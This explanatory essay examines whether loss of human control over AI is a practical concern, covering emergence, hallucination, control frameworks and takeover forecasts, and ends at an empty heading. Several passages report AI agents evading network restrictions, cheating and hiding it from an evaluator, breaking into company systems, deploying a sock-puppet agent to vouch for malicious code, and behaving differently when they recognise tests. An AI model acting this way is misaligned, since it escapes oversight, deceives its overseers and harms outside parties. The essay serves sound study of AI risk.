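# Is loss of human control over AI a practical concern, given emergent properties and hallucinations?

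## What control, emergence and hallucination mean

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition comes from *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the concern in the early decades of computing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, attribute its revival to recent gains in what AI systems can do.

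Current AI systems acquire abilities that nobody designed, which is usually called emergence. They also sometimes state falsehoods as fact, or "hallucinate", including about what they have just done. People disagree about whether these traits make loss of control something that those who run AI systems must plan for now, or whether it remains a remote possibility. The answer depends on evidence, but also on the meaning of several words that writers use in more than one sense.

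### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model begins as a mathematical function whose parameters are random numbers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the function text from across the internet and have it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. After weeks or months, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. In post-training, developers prepare the model for use by training it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which gives a positive score to outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can verify, making similar outputs more frequent.

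Programmers specify a model's learning procedure, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains, but they don't write its skills down at any step. They never enter the fact that apples grow on trees, for example, although the finished model will have learned it. The final parameters look as random as the initial ones, and nobody can read the model's abilities from them, so developers find out what it can do by giving it tasks. These tests are better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent, because a model that fails may only need a different prompt. For instance, models became much better at mathematical problems, without further training, when users told them to think step by step.

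The model described so far only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent, an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps with little human input, by placing it in a loop. Software around the model picks out a command in its output and runs it, for example to search the web, edit a file or send a payment. The software then adds the result to the text from which the model produces its next step. This loop makes mistakes more serious. A person can still ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's wrong output may already be a command, and it stays in the text that later steps build on. In its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) calls agents a "step change" for governance, because greater autonomy leaves less room for human oversight.

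Safeguards are measures that prevent, limit, detect or reverse harmful actions. Some are part of the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Others are outside it, such as restricted permissions, a monitor or a backup copy. Developers need safeguards well before a product launch because they also put models to internal use, which means running them inside the company for training, testing or research, sometimes without ever releasing them to the public.

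### Losing control, by degrees

Control is people's ability to direct, constrain and stop a system reliably and in time. An operator does not have control in this sense if the stop command works only on most days, or takes effect a minute after an AI agent has emptied a database.

Some definitions of loss of control are stricter than that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They wrote in February 2026 that existing systems posed no immediate risk of losing control in this sense. An incident a few months later showed how much the choice of definition matters. The UN panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes what AI agents did, without a human directing the individual steps,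 in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations between May and July. The agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that should have stayed separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

People did stop this activity, so it does not meet the stricter definition. But for a time nobody was reliably constraining those agents, which is enough for a brief, local loss of control in the panel's sense. Using the term this way does not imply a forecast of catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also use it for these events in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, while seeking a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

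Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the "loss of control" framing turns corporate misbehaviour into a technical mystery and pushes liability aside. Their warning about blame is fair, but it does not make the term wrong, because a company can lose control of a system through its own carelessness, as a driver can lose control of a car.

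Losses also differ in size. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a "Loss of Control Playbook" for the safety organisation Apollo Research, placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly; persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From this they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. An office agent deletes a team's calendar, and someone revokes its access and restores the entries.
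- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and containing it is difficult but possible. A payments agent might send a flood of wrong transfers that other banks' automated systems process and pass on, until the costs reach a national scale.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and maximally severe. Human extinction is the standard case, and there is no everyday example.

Stix and colleagues cap Deviation at the economic threshold US agencies use for national-level events, but warn that none of the boundaries is exact. The 2026 break-ins would probably count as Deviation on the panel's account.

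People can also lose control of an AI system in two ways. In active loss of control, the system acts in ways that undermine control, as when a purchasing agent reaches its spending limit, opens a second account and keeps buying. In passive loss, people stop exercising oversight that they still formally hold. For example, a manager who must approve every refund an AI system proposes may, after months of sensible proposals, approve several hundred a day without opening them. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this kind of drift likely.

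Passive loss can occur without anything breaking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety engineering method that treats an organisation and its machines as one control structure. The whole structure can drift outside its safe limits even while each part behaves as intended. In the refund office, the software proposes refunds and the manager signs them, as the procedure requires, but no person decides who gets the money.

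### Three senses of "emergent"

The word "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems, where it describes a property that is hard to foresee from the parts alone, such as the behaviour of an ant colony. By this standard, everything a neural network learns, ordinary or surprising, is emergent, or, in CSET's phrase, "discovered, not designed".

A narrower sense of emergence spread after researchers, mainly at Google, published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in 2022. In this sense, a capability is emergent if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as developers increase a model's size, data and computing power. Other researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from how people score the tests.

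The third sense concerns what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Emergent behaviour is a tendency, in one system or a group, to act in a way that nobody trained for. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for example, lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the risks that arise when several adaptive agents interact.

A property can be emergent in one of these senses but not another. A model learns that the verb "bring" needs an object without a programmer telling it, so its grammar is discovered rather than designed. But skill at predicting text improves smoothly with scale, so grammar is a poor candidate for the narrower sense. Three-digit addition is a better one, because language models could hardly do it until they reached a certain size, and then their scores jumped. Neither is an emergent behaviour, because developers hoped their models would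 write correct sentences and add when asked.

An AI agent can learn a habit that nobody meant to teach it, even without a jump in scale. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

The difference matters when people set limits on a system. If they haven't noticed an ability, they base the limits on an underestimate of what the system can do. With an emergent behaviour, they may have judged the system's abilities correctly and still be wrong about how it will use them.

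### One false statement about a backup

A hallucination is a false or invented output that a model presents as fact. Models learn to predict patterns in text, and according to the panel's Preliminary Report, fluent text is easier to produce than factual text. Documented cases include invented precedents in legal briefs and an invented reduced fare for bereaved passengers. People loosely use the word for any false output, but it is more useful for inventions, which have no basis in anything the model has read or checked.

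Suppose an agent is about to delete an old database, and an engineer first asks it whether last night's backup exists. The agent says yes, but there is no backup. The engineer cannot tell from the answer alone what went wrong, because several different causes could have produced it.

| Label | What would have to be true | What an investigator would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The agent checked real evidence and misread it, perhaps taking last week's file for last night's | A file listing in the log, with the wrong entry picked out |
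| Hallucination | The agent had no evidence of a backup and produced a plausible answer anyway | No check in the log, or a check that returned nothing |
| False action report | The false claim is about the agent's own conduct: it says that it ran the backup, and it did not | A mismatch between the claim and the commands that the agent issued |
| Deception | The agent had information that the backup failed, and the answer belongs to a pattern of misleading people | False answers that cluster where a true one would be costly |
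| Misalignment | The agent is pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the people responsible for it intend, such as getting the task marked complete whether or not the data survive | The same goal at work in other actions, including ones that involve no false statement |

More than one label can fit the same case. "False action report" covers any falsehood about an action, so such a report may be a hallucination or a lie. An agent can be misaligned and still truthful. For example, it could report that the backup is missing and delete the database anyway. An agent can also deceive without being misaligned, if its operator told it to mislead someone else.

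Deception is the hardest label to apply. The panel's Preliminary Report defines it as systematically misleading humans or other agents about a system's knowledge, plans or capabilities. Bengio and colleagues define it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, a definition that rests on observable outputs and assumes nothing about consciousness. Taken literally, this would cover an agent that falsely reports a successful backup every time anyone asks, simply because "yes" is the usual answer in its training text. To distinguish that from a lie, an investigator has to vary the circumstances. If the agent reports failed backups correctly when nothing depends on them, but hides them when the truth would halt its task, hallucination is no longer a good explanation.

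Engineers often need to know how far they can depend on an agent's answers more than why one answer was false. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. For example, two agents might each complete 95 out of 100 backups, with one failing only on files above a known size and the other failing at random. The first agent's failures are more predictable, so an engineer can plan around them.

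Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the statements it gives with 90 per cent confidence are true. A badly calibrated model may report the imaginary backup as confidently as a real one, and users often treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy.

### From a false sentence to lost control

A false statement by an AI system leads to a loss of control only if three conditions hold. First, it must affect a decision through which people direct, constrain or stop the system. The engineer's approval of the deletion is such a decision, but a wrong date in a history essay affects none. Second, there must be no working check that is independent of the agent's own word. If the engineer looks in the backup folder before approving the deletion, the agent's false answer wastes only half a minute. Third,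 the action must happen before people can prevent it, and they must be unable to undo it. This condition is met if the agent has permission to delete the data and does so before anyone discovers the truth, and nobody can restore the data. The engineer then had the authority to stop the agent throughout but no real chance to use it.

None of this requires the AI to have a bad goal. A hallucinated backup would be what Stix and colleagues call a "pure malfunction", meaning one that is not misalignment. They count such malfunctions among the possible triggers of a loss of control, and they expect some to occur even if researchers solve alignment.

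Emergence matters earlier, when people choose an agent's permissions and the checks on it based on what they think it can do and tends to do. A team that believes its agent cannot get around a network restriction has little reason to monitor activity beyond it. If testing missed that ability, or the agent tends to probe its limits even though nobody trained it to, the restriction fails while no one is watching.

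One lost database would be a Deviation at most, and companies lost data long before AI. Loss of control becomes a practical concern if this chain completes often enough, or with enough at stake, in systems that competent people run with ordinary safeguards.

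## The case that unpredictability and fabrication weaken control

People who expect such chains to complete often, or at great cost, generally rely on some version of an argument with three premises:

1. Control needs knowledge of what a system can do. Abilities emerge in training and developers find them only by testing, so this knowledge has gaps.
2. Control needs true information about what the system has done. Models hallucinate, including about their own actions, so some of this information is false.
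3. Control needs time and power to intervene. Agents act quickly and with little human input, so people may learn of an action only after it has taken effect.

If all three hold, people have less control over AI agents than their formal authority suggests.

Each premise combines a requirement with a factual claim. The requirements follow more or less from what control means, but they are slightly too strong. A prison warden doesn't need to know which prisoners can pick locks if the doors would stop the best locksmith. In the backup example, an independent check could replace the agent's own report, and time would matter less if people could restore the data. Control strictly requires only an upper limit on a system's abilities, a trustworthy record of its actions and some way to halt or reverse them. People who think safeguards are enough base their reply on these weaker requirements.

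The claims of fact are empirical, and evidence could weaken each of them:

| Empirical claim | Finding that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Developers miss important abilities before they set an agent's limits | Forecasts and tests that reliably put a ceiling on what a new model can do |
| Agents' false reports reach decisions about control, and nobody catches them | Much lower rates of fabrication, or checks that expose false reports in time |
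| Agents can do serious harm faster than people can stop or reverse it | A record of real incidents in which people stopped agents before lasting damage |

People can keep control if only one of these claims is true. An ability nobody suspected does little damage if the log is accurate and engineers have an hour to read it. But one failure can cause another. Testers may have missed an agent's ability to alter the log, and an agent that takes a hundred actions a minute acts too fast for anyone to check its reports.

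### Warnings without a forecast

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI holds a cautious form of this view. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says people could lose control of an AI agent when three conditions combine: it has a misaligned goal, it can pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. Bengio says all three came together in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". The panel traces misaligned goals partly to training. In reward hacking, for example, a system finds a way to score highly without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure. Greater capability can then help a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal its actions.

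On its page about the incident, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. Its July report, as quoted by the news outlet Rudaw, says there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". That alone would prove little, since employers have no such guarantee about their staff either. The panel's stronger point is that evidence of actual violations is accumulating. It adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, so information may be missing even where each company's records are accurate.

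Tucker and colleagues object that the panel treats the incident mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, when it was a failure of corporate oversight and of the environment in which the agents ran. This matters to the argument because people control that environment, including which networks an agent can reach and how closely anyone watches it. The panel accepts that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it worries that good practice may stop being enough once agents can understand safeguards and plan around them. One incident with weak safeguards can't settle whether that will happen.

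The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, treats loss of control above all as a problem of detection. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly borrow a method from intelligence agencies. Analysts first list "indicators", behaviours that would signal a threat, and then look for "indications", documented cases of those behaviours. The list has seven indicators:

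- scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals
- manipulation of people
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in a new situation
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment during use

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven have appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed products. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology later matched the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident to two of them: unauthorised acquisition of resources and goal misgeneralisation.

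The framework also has a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any indicator, and at level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. At level 4, incidents are widespread, with signs of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening.

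This emphasis on early signs comes from Tkeshelashvili, who expects models that seem normal most of the time to erode oversight gradually, and thinks the most dangerous case is one that people notice too late. The report cites accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where complex systems behaved in ways that operators could not correct in time despite extensive testing. These accidents show that losing control is a concern even if the machine is not hostile. They are less useful for judging how likely a loss of control is because, as the UN panel's Qinghua Lu points out, the same industries also learned to manage their risks through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards.

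When concealment is one of the things to detect, a month without detected incidents could mean that an agent behaved well or that it hid its conduct. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, and that people cannot control what they cannot see. The seven indicators also leave out ordinary hallucination, although false statements that systematically mislead people could count as deception.

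Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also argue that even a five per cent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. They use five per cent as a threshold for action, not as an estimate. They reason that a small chance of enormous harm can justify expensive precautions. But someone who puts the chance at one in a million could accept that reasoning and still disagree about the priority. The indicators help only indirectly to settle that disagreement, because they record behaviour that might precede a severe loss of control but do not measure how often it would lead to one.

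### Systems too capable to hold

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano make a much more alarming forecast. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, with Hinton as host.

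In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of AI takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. Stix and colleagues would class this as a strict loss of control. Christiano called the risk of takeover within three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. In an interview a few days later, which Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if development does not slow. These are his personal judgements, so his reasons matter more than the exact figures.

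Training on human feedback rewards answers that people like, which may differ from answers that serve their goals. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Hinton's remark that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are two very different things. Supervisors can correct this mismatch only while they can tell good work from work that merely looks good. Hinton compares a human overseeing a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

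Christiano doubts that testing will reveal the problem. He says AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A developer could therefore know how a system behaves during testing without knowing how it will behave afterwards. Christiano also expects people to need AI to check other AI, as AI development becomes too hard for humans to follow.

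In this version of the argument, people lack true information mainly because systems lie. Christiano described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. Better factual accuracy would not prevent this kind of purposeful deception, and the takeover argument would be almost as strong if models never hallucinated.

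Finally, Christiano thinks people may lack the time and power to intervene. He describes AI moving from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. A system that resisted control could recruit human allies and spread confusion about whether the AI, its developer or the government was causing the trouble. Companies might also keep going because a competitor would continue without them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano believes security at the leading developers is too weak to prevent theft, so if they paused for safety, a rival could take their models or methods and race ahead. He therefore wants developers to slow down now, before they need to do so in an emergency.

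Hinton's comparison shows why supervision could be hard, but less expert people sometimes control experts. Hospitals, courts and other surgeons can judge a surgeon's technique when a patient can't. This works because the other surgeons are competent and have no reason to cover up a colleague's mistakes. AI checkers would give the same protection only if they did not share the faults or aims of the systems they check. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

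His forecast of speed is more open to dispute. He bases it partly on mathematics, where he argues that the advances AI produced in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. He reasons that AI research resembles mathematics and could accelerate in the same way. But he grants that AI research is messier and more limited by computing power, as the Canadian news site BetaKit reported in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Monitoring leaves time to respond if progress is gradual, as the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to be, but if the change happens within a few months, a warning may arrive when nobody is ready to act on it.

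### Systems too unreliable to trust

A different argument depends on neither superintelligence nor a hidden goal. M. L. Cummings of George Mason University makes it in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. She argues that generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, should have no part in controlling, directing or guiding a weapon until researchers can predict its hallucinations. She extends the ban to every safety-critical system, which she defines as any system that can directly or indirectly cause injury or death.

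Cummings starts with the kinds of reasoning a machine needs to act alone. A drone needs skills, such as staying level, and rules, such as staying inside a given area. When no rule fits, it needs knowledge to form a new plan, and in the most uncertain cases it needs expert judgement. In 2023 a Russian jet flew close to a US MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, communication delays prevented its remote operators from stepping in, and the US air force lost the aircraft.

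Choosing a target can be even harder. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq put up an English sign identifying a factory as a baby milk plant. The United States bombed it and called the sign a ruse to hide biological weapons production, and people still dispute whether the target was legitimate. Cummings thinks generative AI adds invented information to situations like this, where facts are already scarce, even though it may appear to offer the judgement they demand.

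She then treats risk as the likelihood of a bad outcome combined with its consequences. A robot vacuum cleaner can behave unpredictably without hurting anyone, but an unpredictable weapon can kill. She argues that a human supervisor would not solve this, because operators who face a lot of false information under time pressure tend to follow the machine. She therefore considers generative AI unsuitable for fast weapons, even as an assistant.

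Cummings considers it impossible to end hallucinations, so she asks for models that predict when they are likely and how large the error will be. If shadows in tunnels caused a self-driving car to detect objects that weren't there, for example, engineers could make its headlights brighter in tunnels. Her conditions for lifting the ban are a well-funded national programme to develop such models and a new science of testing and certification, including physical ranges where developers can try dangerous systems under controlled conditions.

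Cummings also presents the opposing view that restrictions slow innovation and that neural networks mature only through real-world use. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, did not know how common "phantom braking" was until they had data from the road. Cummings accepts that simulation alone is probably not enough, which is why she wants test ranges. She contrasts the roughly 30 years of military development behind the first battlefield drones with generative AI, which had none before it reached the market.

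Much of her evidence about AI's abilities is old. She cites GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, succeeding in only about 12 per cent of planning attempts, and says that generative AI struggles with mathematics. The results of October 2026 show that the claim about mathematics is badly out of date. But her argument requires only that some hallucinations remain, that nobody can predict them, and that a single one could kill someone.

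The same goes for her claim that neural networks give different outputs each time they run. Developers can remove most of this randomness, but a model that repeats its answers exactly may still respond unexpectedly to a new question.

The wider ban is harder to defend than the ban on weapons. Cummings's case against human supervision depends on time pressure, which is extreme when a weapon is about to fire. Patient notes drafted by an AI system are also safety-critical by Cummings's definition, but a doctor reviewing them may have ten minutes and the original recording, which allows a careful check. Cummings's reasoning therefore supports a ban most strongly where errors are deadly and happen too fast to catch, and supports restrictions or compulsory checks elsewhere.

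Cummings and Christiano also disagree about how better AI would affect the danger. A model that made fewer and more predictable mistakes would ease Cummings's concern, but if it had a misaligned goal, it would worry Christiano more because it would pursue that goal more competently.

### From a wrong answer to a severe loss

Most hallucinations do no serious harm. Suppose a model invents a maximum dose for a heart drug that is ten times the real one. If a student revising for an exam reads it, they get a question wrong. Several conditions would have to change before the same error could contribute to a severe loss of control.

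Three conditions must hold for a fabricated dose to cause serious harm in a hospital pharmacy. The AI agent must be autonomous, so that it writes an order using the dose and no person reads it. Otherwise, a pharmacist can notice the strange dose. The agent also needs permission to unlock the drug cabinet and dispense the medicine, or the order waits in a queue. Finally, the stakes must be high, as they are with a heart drug but not with a mild skin cream. Even then, one hospital would have a terrible accident, perhaps several, before staff disconnected the agent.

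The harm is much greater if many copies fail in the same way. Suppose agents running the same model write 100,000 orders a day across 500 hospitals, and one order in 1,000 is dangerous. A second system checks each order. If the checker misses one dangerous order in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent of the agents', about one dangerous order gets through every ten days. But if the checker is a copy of the same model, with the same false figure, it might approve nearly all of them, or about 100 a day. Copies can also act together. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents did so in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

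An error of this kind could become a limited loss of control. A permanent loss would require more than hallucination, because the hospitals could switch off the agents once they understood what was happening. Random hallucinations could prevent a shutdown only if they repeatedly produced the right false statements to mislead everyone with the authority to disconnect the agents.

People could remain unable to stop the system for two other reasons. The system might consistently act to keep itself running, which requires the kind of misaligned goal that Christiano and Hinton fear. Or people might depend on it so heavily that turning it off would do too much harm. Hospitals that had dismissed their pharmacists and lost their manual procedures could still turn the agents off, but doing so could kill more people than leaving them on.

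## The case that safeguards are enough

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control with methods engineers already use on other unreliable machines. They make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world while people stayed in charge of them. The essay describes what they consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities. It also leaves out military AI, so it doesn't address Cummings's points about weapons.

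### Between trusting the model and approving every action

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that a system can threaten human control only if its capabilities give it power, meaning the ability to change its environment. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the systems' power instead. For example, a purchasing agent can't spend money from an account it can't access, however capable it is.

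This is easier if AI isn't far ahead of its supervisors. The essay compares AI with people who use AI, because people have always used tools to extend their abilities, and denies that AI is more intelligent than they are in any useful sense. It makes an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a player with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. But engineers of nuclear reactors give the fast work to narrow automated tools and keep control of the reactor as a whole.

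Methods of control range from trusting the model's training to keep it safe to having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think relying on training is fragile because a model often lacks the context it would need to recognize that an action is harmful. If someone asks for a persuasive email, for example, the model can't tell whether it is for marketing or for fraud. Having a person approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them, like the refund manager described earlier, or the company loses business to a less careful rival.

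The methods they favour are in between, and most come from fields that already manage unreliable parts. Safety engineers use circuit breakers, which stop a process when it crosses a set threshold. Security specialists apply "least privilege", giving each user only the access that a task needs, and interface designers make actions reversible. Auditors can examine a system periodically, and monitors can alert a person when it behaves unusually. AI safety research has added methods such as using a simple, dependable model to oversee a more capable one.

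Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Companies will try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They regard deception, in which a system behaves well only until it gains power, as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals, and better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

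### Why emergence and hallucination might not matter

On this view, a safeguard outside the model works even if nobody knows everything the model can do and some of what it says is false. Suppose a company gives an agent a read-only account on its customer database. If the next version of the agent is unexpectedly good at writing deletion commands, the database will still reject them. If the agent claims there is a backup when there isn't, no data is lost, because the agent could not have deleted anything.

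But the database's access control is also software and may have flaws. It will stop even a very capable agent unless that agent can find and exploit those flaws. Developers who rely on software barriers therefore still need to know roughly how good a model is at hacking, and that ability can emerge unnoticed.

An agent's false statements can still weaken a safeguard that depends on what the agent reports. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that systems could learn to pass decisions to a person when they are uncertain, which works only if the systems are well calibrated. They also suggest using language models to judge whether a proposed action is safe, but a model that reads the agent's invented backup report may treat it as true. A read-only account has neither weakness because it doesn't depend on the agent's reports.

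One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors were already treating. They argue that failures like this explain why hospitals and other high-stakes users adopt complex AI slowly. But the Epic case also weakens the claim that early trials will screen out bad systems, because the tool passed them.

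The journalist Derek Thompson objects that AI is abnormal because its risks are emergent and unknown even to developers. Replying in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) defend "resilience", or spreading defences across society so that safety doesn't depend on controlling one company's model. These defences don't require anyone to foresee every AI ability, but someone still has to guess which systems an unexpected ability would threaten.

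### Can unreliability protect people?

A second argument is that AI's unreliability protects people. Taking power from them would require a long plan, and a system that invents facts and fails unpredictably would ruin it. If the plan has 200 steps, the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and any mistake ruins the plan, the chance of success is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

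More narrowly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real situations. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race.

Small improvements in reliability greatly weaken this protection. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the same plan succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. An agent can also try again, and with a 13 per cent chance per attempt, 20 independent attempts give about a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. Unreliability therefore offers little protection unless someone notices a failed attempt and can stop the next one.

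Capability and unreliability can also rise together. When a model improves, people give it longer and harder tasks, and it may fail at these as often as its predecessor failed at easy ones. Its error rate in use would then look unchanged, even though it could do things its predecessor couldn't.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the length of a task is no longer much of a barrier in some areas. Google announced in May that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, criticised the announcement because the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and Google released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted it as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Google's setup also included software that killed and restarted agents that did get stuck, so the team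 could be more dependable than the individual agents.

Finally, an AI can cause harm without planning to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Hacking skill and a false premise were enough to cause harm. People supplied the premise in these cases, but a hallucination could also supply one. Unreliability makes a deliberate takeover less likely but accidents more likely, and those accidents get worse as the agent becomes more capable.

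### A developer's case for low risk

Developers also argue that the risk is low, but their argument depends much more on the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues this through eight claims. According to the report, Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and their known misalignment should do little harm. The report also argues that severe misalignment that is both undetected and "pervasive" (present across most situations) is very unlikely, and that safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned only in certain contexts.

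However, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive misalignment that went undetected. Its low risk rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic bases that claim on its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor would put less weight on this evidence. Emergence also matters more to Anthropic's argument than to theirs, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

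In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low".

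In November, Anthropic again rated the risk low, this time for Claude Mythos 5.2. As Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

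*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines how much AI models' awareness of being tested affects automated audits. For each audit transcript, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 35 per cent. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is, and the 43 per cent figure doesn't show by how much.

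Outside scrutiny has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's own report and could not check that report against the underlying evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

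The "low" rating is thus a considered judgement by people who know the models well, but it comes from a company that sells them, and it rests partly on tests that the models increasingly recognise as tests. The rating also covers only catastrophic harm, so the four break-ins are compatible with it.

### Are people with AI a match for AI?

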